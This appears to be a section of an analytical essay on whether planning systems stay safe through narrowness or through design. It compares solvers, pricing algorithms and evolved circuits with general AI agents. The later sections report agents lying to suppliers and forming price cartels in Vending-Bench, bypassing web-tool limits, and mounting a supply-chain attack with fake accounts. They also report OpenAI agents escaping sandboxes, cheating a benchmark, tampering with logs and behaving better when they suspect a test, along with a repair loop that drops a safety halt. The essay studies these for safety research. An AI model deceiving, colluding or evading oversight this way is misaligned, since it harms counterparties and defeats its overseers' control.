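It is impossible to tell from the planners' record whether their safety comes from narrowness or design, because planners like ORION have always had both. A better comparison changes one factor at a time, and there are a few rough historical cases. Solvers became far faster while the problems stayed the same. Some modelers included more of the world in a formulation but used an ordinary solver. Engineers tested candidate circuits in real hardware instead of calculating how they would perform. Economists let very simple programs learn from experience which prices to choose from a short list.

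### Faster search on the same problems

*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that better algorithms made the solver CPLEX about 3,300 times faster at linear programs between 1988 and 2004. Computers became about 1,600 times faster over the same period, for a combined speedup of 5.28 million times. A calculation that took two months in 1988 would have taken about a second in 2004.

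In late 2007, Bixby ran a larger test on mixed-integer programs. He ran twelve successive versions of CPLEX on 1,892 real problems from companies and universities, using identical machines and stopping any run after 30,000 seconds. He multiplied the speedups from each version to the next and got a total of more than 29,000 times from algorithms alone. The largest speedup, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when the developers added ideas that theorists had been publishing for thirty years.

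Multiplying the steps may overstate the total speedup. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of the first and last of those versions, which found a factor of only 67.9. Lodi's figure is probably too low, because a time limit hides the largest gains. If the old version needs a year for a problem and the new one needs 3 seconds, the true gain is a factor of about 10 million, but a test that stops at 30,000 seconds can show at most 10,000. The share of problems solved within the limit, which is easier to interpret, rose from 15% to 67%. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) also points out that the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver maker, designed and analyzed a 21-year benchmark of this kind and had an incentive to show large gains.

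Koch and colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 and 2020. They estimate that hardware became about 20 times faster, while algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones. A mixed-integer problem that took 15 minutes in 2001 therefore takes less than a second. These averages cover only problems that the old solvers could finish. Of the 240 problems in a standard benchmark, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within a day, even on a modern computer. The new solvers typically needed 104 seconds. Koch and colleagues warn that developers had tuned the newer solvers on such benchmarks, which may exaggerate the progress.

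Other kinds of solver improved in a similar way, including SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a list of logical rules. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a contest between SAT solvers from 2019 running on computers from about 1999 and solvers from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so better algorithms had helped about as much as better machines.

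Much of the gain in mixed-integer solving came from examining fewer branches. On one problem in Koch and colleagues' tests, an old solver on an old computer examined 687,056 branches in 411 seconds, while a new solver on a new computer needed 915 branches and 0.03 seconds. Both solvers started with the same range of possible plans, but the new one proved sooner that most of them were not worth checking.

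### What the speed-ups rule out

No solver is known to have begun seeking power when it was made faster. Like AlphaGo's record, this counts against the fear that strong search is dangerous by itself, at least over the range of search strength that solvers have covered. It also rules out the idea that planners are harmless because they are bad at finding plans.

Both explanations predict this result, though, since a faster search still covers only the plans in the formulation. The speed-ups therefore don't favor either.

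Koch and colleagues note that modelers write formulations that current solvers can handle, so outside the benchmarks, formulations have grown along with the solvers. One linear program in a solver maker's collection of practical problems has more than 200 million variables. Much of this growth presumably adds more hours, vehicles and power plants, not new kinds of decision. The stakes were already high in the 1960s, when one of the first successful uses of mixed-integer programming, according to Bixby, was choosing which coal mines the UK's National Coal Board should close.

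### A producer that calculates its effect on the price

A simple planner for an electricity producer treats the market price as a fixed input. More elaborate bidding programs model how the price responds to the producer's own offer, and can calculate when holding back output would be profitable. Ordinary solvers can handle both formulations.

Suppose buyers need 1,000 megawatts for one hour. Rival companies offer 750 megawatts at $30 per megawatt-hour and another 300 at $90, in both cases the plants' running cost. The producer has three 100-megawatt units that cost $20 per megawatt-hour to run. The market accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted offer the price of the most expensive one it needs.

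If the formulation contains a fixed price of $30, each unit earns $1,000 and the solver offers all three. Now the modeler replaces the fixed price with a rule. The price is $30 if the producer offers at least 250 megawatts, because the cheap plants can then meet the whole demand. Otherwise it is $90. The objective is still

> maximize (price − 20) × output

but the four possible offers now look different.

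| Units offered | Output (megawatts) | Price | Producer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | $30 | $3,000 |
| 2 | 200 | $90 | $14,000 |
| 1 | 100 | $90 | $7,000 |
| 0 | 0 | $90 | $0 |

The solver leaves one unit idle. Buyers pay $90,000 for the hour instead of $30,000. Of the extra $60,000, the producer keeps $11,000, its rivals receive $45,000 without doing anything, and $4,000 covers the cost of running more expensive plants.

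This is close to the test needed for the strong narrowness explanation. The objective is still one hour's profit, the only choice is still how many units to offer, and the solver works as before. The only change is one relationship added to the planner's model of the world, and the best plan now uses the producer's influence over the market at its customers' expense. Planners used in authorized security testing behave similarly. Given a formulation that describes a network and its weaknesses, an ordinary planner can produce a plan that gains access to one machine as a step toward another.

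The bidding program is still a weak example of power-seeking. The modeler included the price response on purpose, and an owner who asked for the most profitable offer would probably not call the result unintended. The plan also stays within its bounds, because nothing in the objective rewards buying out a rival or keeping prices high next month. The design can also restrain the wider formulation. If market rules require the producer to offer every working unit, and the modeler adds this as a constraint, the program cannot withhold capacity, however well it models prices.

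### The circuit that became a radio

The bidding program could exploit the price response only because someone had described it. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports a search that found a useful connection nobody had listed.

Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the timing with a capacitor, but he wanted to avoid using one. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a set of candidate designs, combines the best ones, makes random changes and repeats. Each candidate was a list of settings for electronic switches that connected ten transistors. The computer loaded each list onto a real circuit board and measured the circuit's output.

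The score for any signal above 60 cycles a second was

> score = a + k × (lowest f / highest f) × (target − |target − average f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its frequency over 20 quick measurements, and k is a constant. The ratio gives steadier signals a higher score. A signal that holds at 20,000 cycles a second gets 20,000 × k from the second term, while one that averages the full 25,000 but swings between 15,000 and 35,000 gets only about 10,700 × k. Layzell counted output strength, even when the output was only noise, because his early attempts without it never got started.

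Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when examined. They appeared to be picking up and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady throughout the two-millisecond measurement. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

Other circuits depended on their surroundings in stranger ways. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because it had become part of the circuit. Some of the successful oscillators stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

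The evolutionary algorithm had no world model and did not represent radio waves, computers or soldering irons, so it fails Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness as clearly as any planner does. Its menu was also closed, since every candidate had to be a list of switch settings. Yet it found and used a resource that its designer had not offered. This was possible because a short menu limits only which settings a system can choose, and the effects of those settings depend on the physical world.

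A solver works out each plan's score from the formulation, so the physical side effects of its calculations cannot influence its choice. Layzell's scores came from measurements, so the search could favor any physical effect that raised them, even one nobody had anticipated. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not practically have produced the same discovery, because its programmer has to specify beforehand how a circuit can interact with its surroundings. The evolved oscillators did not work when Layzell simulated them, even though he included the stray electrical effects he expected.

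Scoring plans inside a formulation, as most industrial planners do, is therefore an easily overlooked safeguard. Using real measurements weakens this safeguard. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller learned from sensor readings, so an undocumented quirk of a building could have affected its choices, although it still had to satisfy its list of constraints.

The radio was hardly an attempt to gain power. The circuits gained nothing they could use in a later test, and a receiver that amplifies stray signals takes nothing from anyone. The radio is better evidence of how search finds methods nobody specified than of what those methods lead to.

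### Fifteen prices and a memory of one round

All pricing software can do is set a price. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. In each round, each program chose among 15 prices, based only on both programs' prices from the previous round. Each program therefore had 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 numbers recording how well each price had worked in each situation.

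The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. After choosing price a in situation s, a program updates one entry in its table:

> new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiment, sets how much later profits count. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the price with the highest entry. They had no prior information about the market, could not communicate, and were not instructed to cooperate.

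Both programs learned to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the profit from ordinary competition and 100% is what the two firms would earn as a single monopolist. Across a wide range of settings, the programs ended up between 70% and 90%. With three firms the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The rival cut its price in the next round, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both programs then raised their prices back over several rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the price war made the undercutting unprofitable overall.

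An invented example shows why foresight matters. Suppose undercutting earns a firm an extra $4 now and costs it $4 in each of the next five rounds. The later losses count as about $17 when δ is 0.95, so undercutting is a mistake, but only about $2 when δ is 0.35, which makes it profitable. In the simulations, lowering δ to 0.35 reduced the profit gain from more than 80% to 16%, close to the 12% that rounding to the 15 available prices could produce alone. Lowering δ further raised the gain slightly, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect on learning. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish a rival, also made only modest gains.

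These results count against the view that narrowness is enough to make a planner safe. The table of 3,375 numbers did not represent customers, companies or antitrust law, and the programs had far fewer options than ORION. They still gained lasting influence over a market in a way that nobody had programmed. Whether this counts as power-seeking depends on what the operators intended, and a firm might welcome the profits. But of all the cases so far, this one comes closest to a system that gives up an immediate gain to preserve a favorable position.

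The same simulations offer some of the best evidence for safety by design. With the menu and the learning method unchanged, either a short horizon or a lack of memory removed most of the effect.

### German gas stations

Real markets are harder to study because companies rarely reveal what software they use. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied gas stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden shifts in behavior, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to competitors. In an earlier summary with the same title, Clark and Ershov (2023) explain that a station counted as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test.

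A station that adopts the software may differ from its neighbors in other ways, such as having a better manager. To reduce this problem, the researchers estimated the software's effect using adoption across each station's brand. Margins rose by roughly 15%, and only at stations with local competitors. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with places where none had.

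That pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helps each station predict demand, because the software would then also help stations without competitors. Clark and Ershov also report that, where all the stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but not more likely to follow a price rise. These immediate cuts resemble the punishments in the simulations.

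The data do not include which program each station used. If neighboring stations bought the same product, its maker could have coordinated their prices without any program having to learn anything. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by the companies involved.

A lawsuit in California concerns coordination of that kind. Rico (2026), in *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices*, reports that the plaintiffs accuse Marathon, Circle K and other companies of keeping prices high through shared software, Kalibrate. Stations allegedly gave it sensitive data on costs and sales. Even if the plaintiffs prove this, it would be evidence of what people built the software to do, not of what a program learned unprompted.

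### How far do the simulations carry over?

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises real prices "now substantial", and cites studies of Amazon as well as the German one. The dispute is mostly about whether programs like Calvano and colleagues' could be causing the increases.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) argue in *Artificial Collusion* that they could not, partly because learning would take too long. At typical settings, the simulated programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years if firms changed their prices every hour. The simulations also commit both firms to the same algorithm, settings and starting time, even though a firm could do better with a different pricing rule. *Artificial Collusion* suggests that rivals would need an explicit cartel agreement to match each other so closely.

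*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) weakens the objection about time. It tests more advanced algorithms in the same simplified market and finds that they can learn to collude much faster, though only in some runs. The objection about matching starting conditions has more support. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that randomly varying when programs change their prices can reduce collusion, and firms in real markets seldom change prices at exactly the same time.

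Another criticism concerns how to interpret the result. ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine, describes work in which Epivent and Lambin made one program raise its price instead of cutting it, and a price war still followed. If the programs react this way to any disturbance, the price cuts may not be punishments, and prices may be high simply because the programs have learned to compete badly.

Calvano and colleagues had considered that possibility. In about half the sessions of their main experiment, each program had found the best possible reply to the other, and in the rest the programs missed little profit. Programs that had merely learned badly would usually miss more. Their tests with less foresight and no memory also suggest that the strategy depends on future rounds. Epivent and Lambin's result makes it less certain that the strategy is punishment in the ordinary sense.

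The timescale matters less for planner safety than it does to an antitrust agency. Even a slow simulation can show that a narrow learner with very few actions to choose from is able to reach such an outcome, although it cannot show how often deployed software does.

### The comparisons side by side

Both counterfactual questions about ORION now have partial answers from other systems. Broadening the bidding program's picture of the world, while keeping its objective and menu the same, made its plans worse for other people. Giving the pricing programs memory and foresight, without broadening their picture of the world, had the same effect. If industrial planners generally behaved like these programs, they would need both narrowness and design to be safe. However, the harms are mild, and the two answers come from very different programs, one of which is a made-up example.

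| What changed | What stayed fixed | Result | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers became tens to thousands of times faster | Benchmark problems, with their objectives and menus | Better plans sooner, with no known power-seeking | Neither, but weak search is not what keeps planners safe |
| A bidding program took account of its effect on the price | Solver, objective and menu | It withheld output to raise the price | Narrowness, though a rule against withholding would still work |
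| Real measurements replaced calculated scores for circuits | Closed list of switch settings, no world model | Some circuits used stray radio signals | Design, if it includes scoring plans inside a formulation |
| Pricing programs had memory and foresight, instead of lacking one of them | Fifteen prices and the same learning method | Profits rose most of the way to monopoly level | Design |
| All the gas stations in a small German market adopted pricing software | The local market, as far as the researchers could control for it | Margins rose by almost 40% | Unclear, because nobody outside could see the software |

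## What do general AI models do when given a planner's job?

General AI models have a good deal of information about people, computers and markets, which the pricing programs and evolved circuits lacked. Researchers have begun to give these models jobs that a planner could also do. This allows a rough test of the narrowness explanation, because the objective can stay much the same while the system changes. However, the available actions usually change too, which weakens the comparison.

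### Chess with access to the computer

A chess engine works much like a planner. It searches through possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to and outputs the best move it finds. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that classical research on computer chess emphasizes search, evaluation and playing strength. However strong an engine becomes, it can choose from only 20 legal moves on its first turn.

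In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told reasoning models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem before answering. The engine searches chess positions far better than they do, so they were unlikely to win by ordinary play. But the board position was stored as data on the computer, so they could also try to win by changing that data.

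The rules of chess are an enforced limit on the engine because it has no output that would break them. If a player can access the stored position, they are at most an instructed limit, which is a restriction that a system is told to respect but can break.

If a model in that situation altered the board, a defender of the narrowness explanation could attribute this to the model's knowledge of what a computer is, and a defender of the design explanation could attribute it to someone having given the model access to one. The engine has neither the knowledge nor the access, so we cannot tell which difference matters by comparing it with the model.

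### A vending machine for a year

Running a small shop is closer to industrial planning. *AutoVend* (2026) reviews tests that put AI agents in charge of a business and notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after they are made. One of the earliest of these tests is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which a language-model agent (a language model run in a loop with tools) manages a simulated vending machine.

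The early agents were erratic. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that it sold more on weekends. In its shortest run, it could not stock the machine, looked for a support team that did not exist and announced that the business was closing. It then sent an emergency email about "unauthorized fees".

The company Andon Labs now runs a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Demand varies with price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The instructions say that the agent will be judged "solely" on its bank account balance at the end.

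This is an objective that an industrial planner could have, and it is bounded in time.

*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), reports that Gemini 4 Carbon led the rankings in November 2026 with an average of $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports conduct as well as profit for several of the models just behind them. It includes results from the Arena, a version of the benchmark in which several agents run machines at the same location and can trade or cooperate.

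| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
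| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Language models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. Thirteen steps later, it told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested from its current supplier but failed to get. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price.

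### What an inventory solver does with the same goal

An invented example with the same two costs shows what a solver could do in that position. A machine sells one kind of soda, and the formulation allows three prices. Customers buy 60 cans a week at $2.00, 50 at $2.50 and 36 at $3.00. The objective is

> maximize (price − cost) × cans sold

and the cost of a can is a fixed input.

| Price | Weekly profit if a can costs $1.35 | Weekly profit if a can costs $1.00 |
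|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $39.00 | $60.00 |
| $2.50 | $57.50 | $75.00 |
| $3.00 | $59.40 | $72.00 |

The solver sets a price of $3.00 when the cost is $1.35, and $2.50 when the cost is $1.00. The cheaper supply is worth $15.60 a week, or about $800 a year. A fuller formulation would also track stock from day to day, so the solver could order early when deliveries were slow. But it would still treat the supplier's price as a fixed input, and the solver would have no way to ask for a discount, honestly or dishonestly.

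Now the modeler adds a yes-or-no variable x, labeled "claim a rival charges $1.00", and sets the cost to 1.35 − 0.35x. Setting x to 1 lowers the cost to 1.00, and the claim itself costs nothing, so the solver makes it, much as the depot's solver ignored the halt order.

Nobody had to list that option for Opus 5.5, because its general knowledge already included the fact that suppliers respond to competing quotes, and it had an email tool. Email is a single tool, but the model can write anything in a message, so Vending-Bench's short list of tools allows it to do almost anything that can be done in writing.

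The time limit on the objective did little to help, because Opus 5.5 sent the email about the $1.00 sodas on day 6, when the lower price still had almost a year to pay off.

### Cartels and truces

Some of the Arena results look more like power-seeking than the lies do. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an agent that planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In the company's internal business simulations, the same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. These agents could propose an agreement in writing, whereas the simple pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' market could keep prices high only by reacting to each other's prices.

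Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model later moved toward similar coordination anyway, proposing to divide up products or set minimum prices. It also broke 11 truces with rivals.

These results only partly support the narrowness explanation. A system with a broad world model did begin to deceive people when given a planner's objective, but the models behaved differently from one another even though all of them had much the same tools and instructions. GPT-6 Astra earned the most money in the table without lying, and Opus 5.5 gave up the cartels that Opus 5 had joined. If broad knowledge and a wide choice of actions were enough to produce misconduct, these two should have behaved like the others.

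Something besides narrowness and the menu therefore seems to affect conduct. The most likely candidate is training, which shapes what a model is inclined to do. Carlsmith would call this motivation control. But Andon Labs' averages come from only six runs per model, and six clean runs are compatible with a model that lies in as many as 39% of its runs. An inclination is also a weaker guarantee than a missing variable. GPT-6 Sol, a close relative of GPT-6 Astra, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

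### Agents on real systems

Vending-Bench's suppliers are simulated. In 2026, several organizations reported agents that took unintended actions on other people's computers.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or evaded limits in their own web tools. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes most of the behavior as a kind of persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as given.

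When a planner's solver finds no permitted plan, it reports that the problem is infeasible, and the planner automatically stops. A general agent with a web browser can nearly always try something else.

A more serious case occurred in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a routine cybersecurity test. The testers had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines why one model, Claude Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.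 AISI found no resulting harm.

Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. AISI also said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), much as Dantzig's doctor had assumed that a diet needed no explicit limit on salt.

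The largest case involved about 1,200 agents at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents used an unsanctioned message board, although they ran in separate sandboxes, computing environments meant to be isolated. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then worked for days on tricking the scoring program into accepting such cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at the company, according to the report's opening, reprinted by beSpacific (2026). They studied the agents' behavior mostly between July 7 and July 13.

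The agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The break-in meets the definition of power-seeking much more clearly than anything in the planners' record, because the agents gained access their operators had not intended and wanted it as a means to something else. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

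### How often does this happen?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, separate from the October cases, in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic found three of them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, or about one incident per 47,000 transcripts.

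If MISO's five-minute planner, with its 105,000 runs a year, went wrong as often as Claude did in those transcripts, the chance of a year without an incident would be

> (1 − 1/47,000)¹⁰⁵'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 11%

A year without incidents is some evidence that the planner is safer than the agent, but a system no safer than the agent could also go a year without one by chance, though this is fairly unlikely.

Anthropic's first scan also missed an incident from January, which the company found in August while preparing transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Dividing the four incidents by that number would give a misleadingly low rate, because many of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to reach an outside system.

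### Which limits failed?

By definition, a system cannot break an enforced limit, so it means little that such limits are never broken. The important measure is how often limits that people believe to be enforced have gaps. A flawed enforced limit differs from an instructed limit because its builders were relying on a barrier rather than on the system following instructions.

| Case | What was supposed to prevent it | Kind of limit |
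|---|---|---|
| Lies and cartels in Vending-Bench | Honesty and competition law, which the agents' tools did not enforce | Instructed at most |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a web form | A request to stop before the final submission | Instructed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | Instructions that barred logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms | None that applied |
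| Claude models used link-shortening services | A cap on length in their web tools | Flawed enforced limit |
| Claude Mythos 5 reached paid data | Access tokens that the sites gave to any visitor | Flawed enforced limit |
| Four Claude incidents in cybersecurity tests | A supposed lack of internet access | Flawed enforced limit |
| AISI's July test | An expectation that training would prevent social engineering | None that applied |
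| OpenAI's agents | Separate sandboxes | Flawed enforced limit |

Few of the cases in this list involve a model openly defying an instruction. In the clearest case of a broken instruction, Haiku 4.5 apparently submitted the form by mistake, because it expected another confirmation page first. In the four cybersecurity incidents, the test's builders had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration error it could reach the internet.

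Flawed enforced limits are the most common kind in the table and pose the most serious problem for the design explanation. Planners exploit such flaws too, as in trickle flow, but those flaws are in the formulation, where a modeler can look for them. The agents used flaws in web tools, network settings and other organizations' websites, and no single person could have checked them all.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports on automated checks of recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests run inside its sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. Models had made use of configuration errors, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic now also runs a program that blocks escape attempts before they take effect. This program resembles the monitor in a Simplex design, but it has to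 recognize an escape attempt, which is much harder to define than the distance to a wall.

### Why these comparisons are unfair

The agents' instructions were often far more provocative than a planner's objective. Agents in Vending-Bench are told that only the final balance counts. In cybersecurity tests, testers instruct models to break into computer systems, usually after turning off safeguards. An ordinary user asking for help with stock control creates much less pressure to cheat, so the rates of misbehavior in these tests are poor estimates of the rates in everyday use.

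Another difficulty with artificial settings is that a model may not believe they are real. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was a test. It was partly right, since Andon Labs builds such problems into the simulation. The model placed small orders, paid about 40% more for the same goods and finished twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution.

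Suspecting a test can also change how often a model cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in a setting built to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added sentence said that the setting was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

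If newer models behave better when they recognize a test, their test results will make them look safer than they are. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It criticizes Anthropic for offering little estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

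The opposite bias is also possible, because a model may attack more readily if it thinks its victims are imaginary. AISI tested this by replaying the July scenario and telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This is evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the target was imaginary. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

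The most serious problem for the dispute about planners is that every general model in these cases had far more ways to act than a planner, as well as a broader world model. The models' misconduct therefore does not show which of the two differences mattered.

### The experiment that would separate them

A better test would keep the general model and change only its interface. In chess, researchers could give the same model the same instruction to win under three conditions:

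- **Moves only.** A small program accepts one legal move per turn and discards everything else the model writes.
- **Open but instructed.** The model has access to the computer, along with an instruction to win only by playing legal moves.
- **Open.** The model has the same access and no such instruction.

Comparing the two open conditions would measure how much an instruction restrains the model. Comparing the moves-only condition with either of them would measure what the closed menu adds when the model's knowledge stays the same. Giving the engine access to the computer would complete the design, but the result is predictable because the engine has no output that could use the computer.

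One drawback of using chess is that a model limited to legal moves could not tamper with the game, so the tampering count would always be zero as long as the small program that reads its moves worked. Researchers would learn something only from what the model tried, such as illegal moves or text meant to exploit that program.

A version with vending machines would be more informative. In its restricted condition, each agent could choose only order quantities and prices, as an inventory solver does. The agents couldn't lie to suppliers, but they could still try to keep prices high by punishing rivals who undercut them, as the much simpler pricing programs seem to have learned to do. If a general model found such a strategy sooner than a narrow planner with the same options, or pushed prices higher, the extra harm would come from its broader knowledge or better reasoning. If it competed normally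 in this condition but formed cartels as soon as it had email, the limit on its options would have been preventing much of the harm.

Such a study looks affordable. If misconduct occurs in 30% of open runs and an instruction cuts it to 10%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 60 runs in each of the three conditions, or 180 in all. Andon Labs puts the cost of a simulated year at $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so 180 one-year runs would cost roughly $19,000 with the first model or $146,000 with the second. Researchers would also need to vary what the agents were told about being tested, because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could make any of the three interfaces look safe.

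## How do language-model agents write problems for solvers, and which safeguards remain?

In Vending-Bench, a language model chose every action itself. Language models also write the formulation of a problem and leave an ordinary solver to choose the plan. Until recently, specialists wrote these formulations. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Gurobi survey in which 82% of respondents held a master's degree or a doctorate. If a language model writes the formulation, a depot manager could use a solver by describing the problem in a few sentences.

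The solver is still narrow, but a language-model agent with a broad world model now writes its objective and action menu. Some of the planners' safeguards depended on a person writing both.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the manager of the invented depot sends a short request for the cheapest plan, with the same figures as before. The depot has 100 parcels to send each day from Monday to Friday, and its own vans can carry 80 of them. A courier charges $3 a parcel, and a leased van that carries 40 parcels a day costs $200 a week. Because of the gas leak, nothing may leave after Tuesday.

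Xie (2026), in *ORPilot*, describes an open-source system that would handle such a request in stages, most of them run by a language model.

1. **Read the request.** An interviewing agent asks one question at a time until it can state the objective, the decisions, the rules and the data. It then shows the user a summary to correct. The useful question here is what should happen to the 300 parcels due after Tuesday, because the request doesn't say.
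2. **Collect the data.** A second agent tells the user which tables to supply. A third writes a script for any missing numbers, such as distances between addresses.
3. **Write the formulation as code.** The variables are the parcels that go by own van, leased van and courier each day, plus a yes-or-no variable for the lease. If nobody asked about the 300 parcels, the agent may write two rules for Wednesday that conflict: 100 parcels leave, and no parcels leave.
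4. **Run it.** The code runs in a sandbox, and the solver reports that no plan satisfies all the rules.
5. **Read the error.** ORPilot sends the error message and the old code back to the language model. Some systems also ask the solver for a minimal set of conflicting rules, such as the two for Wednesday. That set shows where the conflict is but not which rule to change.
6. **Repair.** The language model writes a new version, and the loop repeats up to a limit that the user sets.
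7. **Explain.** Once the solver returns an optimal plan, a last agent describes it in plain English.

At the depot, the result depends on the repair.

| Repair | Cheapest plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the 100-parcel rule after Tuesday | Send 20 parcels a day by courier on Monday and Tuesday, then stop | $120 |
| Drop the 100-parcel rule all week | Use no courier and no leased van, and deliver as few parcels as you like | $0 |
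| Drop the halt | Lease the van and deliver all week | $200 |

The solver can prove that each plan is the best one for its formulation, but only the first is what the manager meant. In the earlier version of this example, the solver bypassed the halt using a free variable that the modeler had added. Here no such variable is needed, because the repair removes the halt itself. The loop would then stop, since the solver has reported success.

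The manager would probably notice vans leaving on Wednesday. A dropped rule about, say, drivers' rest periods would be harder to spot.

### How much the language model writes

The early systems differed in how much they left to the language model. Microsoft's OptiGuide, from 2023, started from a supply-chain formulation that people had written. When a planner asked a what-if question, GPT-4 translated it into a change to the code, and the solver ran again. Xie reports accuracy above 90% in OptiGuide's deployment at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

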